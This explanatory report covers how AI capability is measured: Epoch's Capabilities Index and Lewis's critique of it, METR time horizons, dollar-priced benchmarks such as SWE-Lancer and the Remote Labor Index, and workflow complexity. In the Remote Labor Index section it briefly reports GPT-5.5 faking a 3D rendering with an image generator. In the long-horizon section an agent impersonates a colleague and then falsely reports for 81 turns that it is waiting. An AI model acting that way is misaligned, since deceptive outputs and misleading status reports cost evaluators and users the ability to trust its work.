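Krsteski and Meyer, like Nguyen and Fithian, fitted curves of this kind to individual agent tasks. METR's formula belongs to the same family, except that METR measures difficulty directly, as the logarithm of the time a human takes.

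Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied the two-parameter version to individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks, and to WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code. Some WeirdML questions have answers that a model can guess, and others have a maximum score below 100%. Epoch therefore rescaled each raw accuracy before fitting:

$$p = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{raw}}-\text{guessing rate}}{\text{maximum}-\text{guessing rate}}\right).$$

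If guessing gives 20% and the maximum is 90%, a raw accuracy of 55% is rescaled to 50%. Estimates of a single question's discrimination can also be extreme when few models have answered it. For the mathematics questions, Epoch added a penalty strong enough to keep 95% of the discriminations within a factor of ten of the middle value.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's main product of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which treats a whole benchmark as one task. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

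$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its discrimination. Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 1$. The log-odds of 88% are about 2 and those of 27% about −1, so the models lie 3 units apart. On a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 2$, the same two scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

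Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in this way, linking them through models tested on more than one. A model needs at least four results to receive a score. The equation does not fix the scale's zero or unit size, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Ratios between scores depend on where the zero is set, so a score of 150 does not mean a model is 15% more capable than one at 130.

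The table gives some of Epoch AI's values as of September 1, 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

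Scores have risen quickly since then. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The order of these five is uncertain, given margins of error of about three points either way, like Fable 5's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November.

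Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below its October score, and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points below.

#### What Epoch says the scale supports

According to Epoch AI, only the differences between values are meaningful. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a steeper trend in the index as a sign of faster progress. By that reading, progress became more than twice as fast with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score rose by 14 points a year among these models, compared with 6 among earlier ones.

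When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, close to the four months that METR estimated from its own tasks in January 2026. Epoch does not claim that everything else rises in step with the index.

The index also has acknowledged weaknesses. Developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks or publish only their best results. Epoch counters selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but this doesn't remove the effect of training for a benchmark.

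A single score also doesn't show whether a model is stronger in some fields than in others. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led the general index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Anyone who chose a coding agent by the general index would have picked the weaker model for software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in software engineering across most generations of Claude.

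Epoch AI's domain-specific indices can't show which field is improving fastest. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each one to match the general index, which removes any difference in their overall rates of progress.

### Lewis's argument

Lewis argues in an August 2026 essay that neither the ECI nor any other available measure is an interval scale of AI capability, on which one unit represents the same difference in capability at every point.

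1. Claims about how much better a model is, or how fast AI is improving, need an interval scale.
2. Getting from a score to what people care about takes two steps: from the score to the trait that the test measures, and from that trait to the thing they care about. Equal intervals survive only if both steps preserve them.
3. In a fitted index, an assumed curve sets the intervals in the step from score to trait.
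4. People design benchmarks around current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.
5. The trait is a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is only loosely related to what people care about.
6. Therefore no available measure is an interval scale of capability.

A 100-metre sprint time is a good measure of speed because it almost exactly captures what people mean by the word, so someone who takes 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. Running speed is only loosely linked to football ability. Other things being equal, running faster makes someone a better player, but running twice as fast doesn't make them twice as good. A loose link like this can support a guess about who is better, but not about how much better they are.

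#### The assumed curve

The link function is the curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Epoch uses the logistic curve, $\sigma$, by convention, so a percentage point gained near 0% or 100% counts for more than one gained near 50%. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% would make every point on a benchmark count the same. Lewis cites a comparison of the two curves in the paper behind the ECI. They explained 86.41% and 86.83% of the variation in scores, so they fit almost equally well, but they imply different intervals on the ability scale.

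Data can in principle show which curve fits better. Chess organisations replaced one curve with another because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. For AI benchmarks, the evidence would have to come from scores near 0% and 100%, which are too noisy to help.

Lewis regards the choice between common curves as a minor problem, because changing it would leave the broad trend much the same. The more serious assumption is that all benchmarks share one shape of curve, apart from shifts and stretches. Suppose instead that each benchmark has its own rising curve $f_b$. For any increasing function $g$,

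$$f_b(C_m) = (f_b\circ g^{-1})\big(g(C_m)\big).$$

Replacing every capability $C_m$ with $g(C_m)$, where $g$ is any increasing function, leaves the predicted scores unchanged if the benchmarks' curves are adjusted to match. An exponential $g$ turns steady progress into explosive progress, and a logarithmic one turns it into a slowdown. If the curves can be adjusted this way, the results alone determine only the order of the models. Lewis sees no reason why tests of different kinds should share one curve, and the plots on Epoch's site look only roughly S-shaped.

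An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Few people believed this, and many had found GPT-4 the more impressive advance. The paper suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later gap feel smaller, or that thin data may have distorted the older models' scores. Lewis offers a simpler explanation, which is that the sizes of the gaps came from the modelling assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's sense of progress.

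#### Tests built around current models

A benchmark is useful to its builders if it separates today's models and the next few, so the benchmarks in the index change as the models do. If new benchmarks are more sensitive to small improvements, the same real progress produces larger gains in raw scores. The two-parameter model can correct for this only if its assumption of a shared curve holds.

Lewis thinks this could explain some of the acceleration in 2024. Epoch reported in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and the mathematics index. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML V2, stayed steady. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice when he removed Epoch's penalty on extreme values. Many of the new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding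 and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination, did not change in this way.

METR's collection may have a similar fault. Very short tasks make up roughly its easiest quarter, and most of the others are much longer. A long task resembles a chain of short steps that must all succeed. An agent that completes each step 95% of the time would finish a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that completes each step 98% of the time would finish it 67% of the time. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once agents had mastered the short tasks and started to pass the long ones. The same mismatch can also make an agent's fitted horizon fall when it passes more tasks. When Lewis changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes, its fitted 50% horizon fell by about 25%.

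Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may seem to discriminate less only because recent models score close to the maximum on them, or newer benchmarks may really discriminate better and the index may have corrected for this properly. He did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone because the data were already sparse. Epoch attributes the steady trend on WeirdML to the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools, and notes that only about a year of the results predate reasoning models.

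Epoch's checks do not resolve the dispute. Epoch compared eight growth curves and prepared the data in four ways, but for the ECI, every version used the same fitted scores. If the scale stretched in 2024, every version would show an acceleration. The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizon is also weaker confirmation than it seems, since both could have the same distortion.

#### The time horizon as a transformed score

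METR's time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, so it looks like the best candidate for a real scale. Lewis found, however, that it is close to an exponential function of the plain pass rate on METR's tasks. Each additional six percentage points correspond to roughly one doubling:

$$h \propto 2^{s/6},$$

where $s$ is the pass rate in points.

The spread of task lengths explains most of this. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, an agent would have to pass about another 7.5% of them each time its horizon doubled, which is close to the observed six points. Lewis accepts that this is a finding about tasks and not just a result of how the terms are defined, because METR timed people independently of the agents' results. But it means that the same progress can appear as a straight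 line in the pass rate and a steep exponential in hours.

If capability were proportional to the horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 to 719. Both estimates are very uncertain, and at 80% success the rise is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any update that more than doubles the horizon would lead to the same strange conclusion, because the increase is larger than the previous total.

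The same update raised the ECI score by 5 points, about a fifth of the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. This roughly matches the increase in time horizon, since 5 points should correspond to one doubling and the measured increase was 1.3 doublings, but the two measures give different impressions of how large the advance is.

Lewis suspects that the exponential arises because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. Psychologists build this pattern into models of how long test-takers need. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals on tasks from maintaining METR's own code, but few people would call them ten times as capable. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is a closer measure of capability than the horizon itself. Someone who cares about hours of labour could still reasonably prefer the horizon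 in hours.

#### From benchmark ability to useful ability

Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only success on questions like those in the test, and it would still be unclear how that success relates to ability in the whole subject. Suppose two pupils answer six and four mathematics questions out of ten correctly. Their odds of a correct answer are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25, but this does not show that the first pupil is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

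Epoch's trials on its own work show that the gap can be wide for AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. The models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended work such as designing experiments. Hong and colleagues explain the gap partly as Lewis would, by noting that developers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier models and limit them to work that is easy to grade.

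### What the argument leaves standing

Rankings are still meaningful, because a model that scores higher across many benchmarks is probably more capable, as Lewis says. Some comparisons of the size of gaps are meaningful too. People can agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, without having a unit of democracy, and they can make similar judgements about large gaps between models.

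The broad trend also changes fairly little with the choice of curve, provided all the benchmarks use the same one. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like Epoch's. This suggests that models are improving, but it is little help in judging how fast, because ranks depend on how often companies release models. If a company split one large upgrade into 100 small releases, the ranks would rise sharply without any extra progress.

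In the comments on the forum version of the essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader claimed that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. That is an overstatement, since Epoch's published guidance still calls the ECI linear and treats changes in its slope as changes in the speed of progress. Another reader argued that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units. Their growth rates match closely, which supports this view, and Lewis likewise describes the two charts as one picture with a transformed axis.

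In a longer comment, one person questions whether equal intervals are the right standard. Temperature was not simple to measure either, because thermometers based on different physical effects can agree at two fixed points and disagree elsewhere. The commenter writes that engineers list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking where it fails. This does not require equal intervals. Epoch AI already converts each ECI value into an expected score on every benchmark, which anyone can test. An employer could likewise plot its own agents' success rates against the index and use whatever curve fits, though the result would hold only for that employer's kind of work.

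These predictions also depend on which tests the index uses. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the internal and public data. Relying on agent G alone has the same weakness.

Others prefer not to reduce capability to one number. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and showing samples of different models' work side by side. Lewis also favours concrete questions with their own indicators, such as counts of security incidents for cyber risk. He considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI as a whole.

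## Money as the unit

Money has a true zero and equal steps, which fitted ability scales lack, and people already use it to compare different kinds of work. Several benchmarks therefore price each task and add up the prices of the tasks an agent passes. The meaning of the total depends on what a task's price measures.

### Price, value and cost

Price is what the buyer pays for the work. Value is the most the buyer would have paid rather than go without it. Cost is what the producer gives up to do it, mainly time that could have earned money elsewhere.

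Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects one brand of credit card. The fault loses the shop $2,000 of profit a week, and its own staff can't get to it for four weeks, so an immediate repair is worth up to $8,000. A freelancer does the job for $500. It takes five hours, which the freelancer could have sold elsewhere for $60 each, so the cost is $300. Both sides agree to a sale only if they expect that

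$$\text{cost} \le \text{price} \le \text{value}.$$

The price is therefore an upper bound on the cost and a lower bound on the value, but doesn't show how far it is from either. In this case, the value is 16 times the price.

Now suppose an agent can make the same repair for $4 in model fees plus an hour of checking by an employee paid $60 an hour. The cost drops to $64, and competition between sellers would push the price down towards that. The repair is still worth $8,000 to the shop. A benchmark that recorded the job at $500 would credit the agent with $500, which is less than the repair is worth to the shop and more than clients would go on paying.

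### SWE-Lancer

The best-known benchmark with priced tasks is OpenAI's *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It uses 1,488 software tasks from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with payouts totaling $1 million, and reports both an agent's pass rate and the dollars the agent would have earned.

| Type of task | Tasks | Total price | Average price | Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
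| Coding | 764 | $414,775 | $543 | 21.1% |
| Manager | 724 | $585,225 | $808 | 47.0% |
| All | 1,488 | $1,000,000 | $672 | 33.7% |

In a coding task, the agent has to fix a bug or build a feature. Prices range from $50 for a small repair to $32,000 for a large feature. To pass, the agent's code must pass end-to-end tests, which operate the whole application as a user would. These tests therefore don't depend on the names the agent gives its functions, unlike the tests for the Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified. Experienced engineers verified each test three times.

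In a manager task, the agent reads several freelancers' proposals for a job and picks one. It passes if it picks the same one as the manager the client had hired, even though another proposal might have worked as well. Because payouts are for freelance jobs, a correct choice presumably earns the price of the whole job, far more than a client would pay someone to read a few proposals. Manager tasks account for 59% of the total payout. If each had four proposals, an agent that wrote no code and chose at random could expect to earn about $146,000.

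Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most in the first results, about $403,000, according to Engineering Enablement's *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*, a newsletter's summary of the paper. It originally passed 26.2% of the coding tasks in the public subset, called SWE-Lancer Diamond. The company blog Digital Applied reports OpenAI's figures for two later models, 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was released in early 2026.

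The old and new SWE-Lancer scores are only roughly comparable. The July 2025 version of the dataset no longer needs an internet connection, which had been a main source of variation in results, according to an update to OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The later scores are also given only as percentages, without the dollar totals that set the benchmark apart.

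The version of *SWE-Lancer* in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of benchmark software, still reports both numbers. It leaves out three faulty coding tasks, and the remaining 460 tasks all come from one client, Expensify, which makes software for expense claims. Prices in the public subset therefore reflect how one company pays freelancers.

### Why price did not predict success

OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with success on SWE-Lancer, which is puzzling if expensive jobs take longer. Kwa wrote in his note for METR that he still didn't know why.

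The published totals fit OpenAI's finding. If agents tended to fail expensive tasks, their share of the money would be smaller than their share of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 33.7% of the tasks but earned 40.3% of the money. The tasks it passed were worth about $804 on average, and those it failed about $605. Part of this difference arises because manager tasks were both easier and better paid. If price had made no difference within each type, the model would have earned

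$$0.211 \times \$414{,}775 + 0.470 \times \$585{,}225 \approx \$363{,}000.$$

It earned about $40,000 more than that. This is weak evidence that agents do better on expensive work, because passing a single $32,000 coding task would account for about $25,000 of the excess. Results on the public subset are similar. Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI's SWE-Lancer Benchmark* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800, or 41.5%, while its pass rates imply that it solved about 37% of the tasks. Passing a few expensive tasks could hide a tendency to fail the others, so these totals can't replace a task-by-task analysis.

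Noisy prices are the simplest explanation for the lack of correlation between price and success, but they are probably not enough to explain it. Clients' budgets and freelancers' rates vary, which weakens the correlation. If hours of work had a true correlation of −0.4 with success but explained only a quarter of the variation in prices, the correlation between price and success would be −0.2, which is still easy to detect with 1,488 tasks. For the correlation to be undetectable, hours would have to explain less than about 2% of the variation in prices, which is hard to believe in a market where freelancers sell their time.

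Clients can also raise the price of a job that nobody has taken. The effect on the correlation depends on why the job was still open. If freelancers had tried and failed, a higher price would be a sign of difficulty, which makes the puzzle worse. If few people had noticed the job, or the client needed it before a release, the increase would reflect urgency and be a poor measure of how hard the code was to write.

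Expensive jobs may also come with better instructions. A client spending $10,000 has more reason to write a careful specification than one spending $50, and the extra detail could help an agent enough to make up for the harder work. Comparing results on similarly priced tasks with more and less detailed instructions would test this.

The way tasks were selected is another possibility. The forum post *naterush's shortform* notes that the project's maintainers set the prices as bounties, and that Expensify's staff discussed whether an issue was self-contained enough to offer to outside contractors. An expensive job that meets this standard may be long, but it is unlikely to depend on years of knowledge about the company's code. Selecting jobs this way would remove many of the expensive tasks that agents would be most likely to fail.

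Selection and better instructions seem more plausible explanations than noise alone, though there is no direct evidence for either. The explanation matters to anyone who selects tasks by price to make a benchmark harder. A copy of the SWE-Lancer code listed by Ecosyste.ms includes a "Lite" set of 174 tasks, each worth over $1,000. The Lite set costs less to run than the full set, but it is no harder if price doesn't track difficulty.

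### The Remote Labor Index

Programming is a small part of freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, who received an average of $41 for handing over a past project. Each project has the client's brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable, and the hours and price the professional reported. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations and audio editing. The researchers excluded work that involves dealing with a client or a team, and also back-end software development, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web viewer.

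An agent passes if a majority of three human evaluators decide that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost everything fails. Evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

The benchmark's "dollars earned" is the total price of the projects an agent passes. A second money measure, "autoflation", is the fall in the cost of buying all the projects when the client uses the cheapest acceptable option for each:

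$$1-\frac{\sum_j \min(H_j, A_j)}{\sum_j H_j}.$$

Here $H_j$ is the professional's price for project $j$, and $A_j$ is the lowest cost at which any tested agent completed it, or infinity if none did. An agent that completes a $200 project for $10 adds $200 to its dollars earned but only $190 to the saving. The formula assumes the client knows in advance which option will work, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking the results.

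At the benchmark's release, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports pass rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These rates are still far below the scores on most coding benchmarks, although the results include no model newer than Fable 5, from June 2026.

Better harnesses contributed to the increase. The researchers now allow up to 24 hours per project and have a second agent criticise the first one's work. The original limit was one hour (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

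Human evaluation is still necessary because automated judges pass too much work. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on earlier models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to design a bathroom and render it from a 3D model. It instead made an attractive picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A judge that looked only at the picture could easily miss the deception.

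The projects also help explain the SWE-Lancer puzzle. Brand and Burnham note that the freelancers' reported hours correlate well with their pay, so noise does not hide the link between price and time here. Yet the agents' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as human time increases. A long animation may consist of many fiddly steps that a program can do quickly, while a professional can transcribe a piece of music in little time but current models can't do it. Such differences between kinds of work can't fully explain the SWE-Lancer result, because the Center for AI Safety acknowledges that within coding, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for agents.

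The same price also buys different amounts of work in different fields. The average freelance project cost $632.60 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. Brand and Burnham compare this with APEX-Agents, where the average task takes a professional about two hours. Two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average freelance project. A combined dollar score would give the legal task more weight because lawyers charge more, even if the freelance project was harder for the agent.

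### How a few tasks dominate the total

In SWE-Lancer, a $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 fixes at $50 each. Completing that feature adds 3.2 percentage points to an agent's share of the available money but only 0.07 points to its pass rate. The first results from the Remote Labor Index show how prices can change the ranking of agents. The number of projects each agent passed can be calculated from the published percentages.

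| Agent | Projects passed | Pass rate | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 |

GPT-5 passed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned 38% more. With so few passes, the difference could easily be luck. The most expensive project cost over $10,000, more than the $6,626 all seven tested configurations earned together. A single mistaken pass on that project would have put any configuration far ahead of the others. Mazeika and colleagues therefore audited every deliverable that evaluators had accepted.

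The effective sample size, which in the ten-task example was smallest for the weighting by hours, shows how much wider the margins of error become. Suppose the prices follow a lognormal distribution, as the Center for AI Safety found for the hours. The average price is then $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the median, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the logarithms, and the effective number of tasks works out as

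$$m_{\text{eff}} = m\,e^{-\sigma^2} = m\left(\frac{\text{median}}{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

Prices are skewed, with a median of $200 and a mean of $632.60, so the 240 projects measure an agent's share of the money about as precisely as 24 equally priced projects would. Claude Fable 5's pass rate of 15.8% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points. If its share of the money were also 15.8%, and its success did not depend on price, the margin would be about 14.6 points, giving a range of roughly 1% to 30%.

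Scale Labs' leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranks agents by pass rate, not by dollars. Revelo, a company that builds evaluations for AI developers, also counts every job equally in its set of 20 newer freelance jobs, though it lists what each client paid. With only 20 jobs, weighting by price could make the result depend on two or three of them.

### Value without a price paid

Some benchmarks use dollar amounts that no client ever paid. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) prices over 1,100 programming tasks with a statistical model that predicts a job's budget from the skills in its listing. Two jobs with the same skill tags get the same price even if one takes ten times as much work. The paper also reports an average price of about $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at that average come to about $337,000.

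GDPval, from OpenAI, uses economic data to choose its tasks rather than to score them. It covers 44 occupations that involve a lot of digital work, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. A typical task is to prepare a spreadsheet with a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts compare the agent's output with a professional's and record a win, a tie or a loss.

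In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The combined 74% is a pass rate, with the professional's work as the standard. National output determined which industries to include, but every task counts the same, and each occupation has the same number of tasks, whatever its payroll. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of GDP that agents could produce. The tasks also come with everything the agent needs, except what it can find on the web, and require no discussion with a client.

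Some benchmarks measure an agent's profit in a simulated business. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees, and its score is the money it ends up with. Unlike a benchmark of separate tasks, this penalises bad decisions, because an agent that orders too much stock loses money it needs later. But early profits can pay for later growth, so an agent that ends with twice as much money as another may have made only slightly better decisions. The simulator's designers also decide how customers and suppliers behave, so the scores don't estimate what an agent would earn in a real shop.

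### Lewis's case for money

Lewis favors economic measures even if money is not a good scale of capability. He argues that what a customer will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to that customer, though not how much more capable the model is. People would also understand why a doubling of unemployment mattered without the explanation they would need for a score of 300 on Epoch's capabilities index. Most accounts of AI transforming the world include drastic economic changes along the way, so if those changes are missing from the statistics, the transformation may not have happened yet.

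Lewis accepts that these measures have faults too. The economic indicators are inconsistent, since AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment are hard to find. Businesses may also take years to make use of what a model can do, in which case today's spending understates its capability.

This argument supports measures of what people pay and what happens to the economy. It gives much less support to SWE-Lancer's dollar totals, since no client bought the agent's work. The dollars only weight passes and fails, so every flaw in the tests also affects the total. As with a count of passes, an agent with twice the total isn't necessarily twice as capable.

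#### Falling prices

Prices may fall once agents can do the work. Suppose one agent passes tasks worth $400,000 at the prices a benchmark recorded, and its successor passes tasks worth $800,000. If clients by then pay only a quarter as much for such work, the successor's output would sell for $200,000, and it would appear half as good as the first agent despite doing twice as much work. Keeping the old prices avoids this, just as economists measure growth at constant prices, but the result is no longer an estimate of income. General inflation raises prices, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust for it, so their totals probably understate what the same human work would cost today.

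Evidence from freelance markets is mixed. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of about 2.26 million Upwork contracts between 2021 and early 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7%, and hiring shifted towards cheaper freelancers. That shift lowers what clients pay on average, but it does not show that the price of any given job fell. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, though both companies have a commercial interest in this more hopeful finding. Both studies' findings could be true if routine jobs are getting cheaper while clients commission more ambitious ones.

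#### Unpaid work and harmful mistakes

Much valuable software work has no price. When a volunteer repairs a free library that thousands of companies use, the repair has zero weight in a dollar score, though a pass rate at least counts it as one task. Routine maintenance inside a company also rarely has a separate price, so a benchmark built from freelance contracts will overrepresent the work that firms outsource.

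Prices also leave out the harm a wrong result can do. Suppose two jobs are each worth $1,000 to the client if done correctly, and an agent gets each right 90% of the time. One changes the colour of a button, and a mistake costs almost nothing. The other changes how a payroll program calculates tax, and an undetected mistake costs $20,000. If $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of a correct result and $L$ the loss from a wrong one, the expected benefit before paying for the work is

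$$pV-(1-p)L.$$

This is $900 for the button and a loss of $1,100 for the payroll program. The agent would have to be right more than 95% of the time for the payroll job to be worth giving to it without further checks. SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index would treat the two jobs alike if they had the same price, because both benchmarks count a failure as zero earnings, never as a loss.

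## Workflow complexity

Neither a task's price nor the hours it takes a person measure how complex the workflow is. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to give a new employee "the usual access". An experienced administrator might need 15 minutes, but the job is complex in five ways.

| Dimension | In this job |
|---|---|
| Dependent steps | The agent can't add an account to a project before the account exists |
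| Tools and applications | The staff database, the login system and the chat program |
| Information to find | Which team the employee is joining |
| Unclear or changing requirements | What "usual" means, and whether the employee switches teams midway |
| Other people | The employee's manager has to approve |

Xu and colleagues describe similar differences with the terms work openness and work persistence. Work openness is how much of the relevant information, rules and interfaces an agent has to discover during the job. Work persistence is whether the agent's responsibility ends when it delivers a result or continues while other people review the result and new events reopen the job. A SWE-bench task has low persistence because it ends when the agent submits its patch.

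### Long tasks and complex tasks

A long task can be very simple. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task can go on for thousands of steps, but it needs no planning, outside information or other people.

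A short task can go wrong when it depends on contacting a colleague. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

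The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of a task's complexity. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may reflect a weak agent rather than a demanding task.

### The chain calculation

Dependent steps matter because errors can accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

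$$P = p^n.$$

At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the time. At 99.9% it completes them 90% of the time. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which an agent succeeds with probability $s$:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task at 99% accuracy per step, and a 693-step task at 99.9%. This gain of less than one percentage point per step would hardly show on a benchmark of short tasks, but it lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

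The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects its mistakes. Unequal steps make the result somewhat worse. If one of the 100 steps succeeds only half the time and the average is still 99%, the chance of finishing falls from 37% to 30%. Making that step fully reliable would double the chance of finishing to 61%, so a developer gains more from finding and fixing the weak step than from slightly raising average accuracy.

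The assumption that errors are independent fails more seriously. Qwen3-32B, the best model in Sinha and colleagues' main experiment, got the first addition right almost every time, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same decline. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models did worse at turn 100 when the record contained more mistakes, so one error made the next more likely. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record was perfect, because the record was long.

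Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering. When Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps models could complete in a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. At a 50% success rate, those lengths would correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.97% and 99.84%.

Agents also repair some of their errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that 69.5% of runs never recovered after a first mistake, which means that about 30% did. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), between 39% and 44% of successful runs on 36 tasks included an error that the agent noticed and fixed. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the formula becomes

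$$P = \big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n.$$

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. That chance rises to 50% if the agent repairs 30% of its errors, and to 90% if it repairs 90% of them. The ability to recover from errors can therefore matter as much as accuracy per step.

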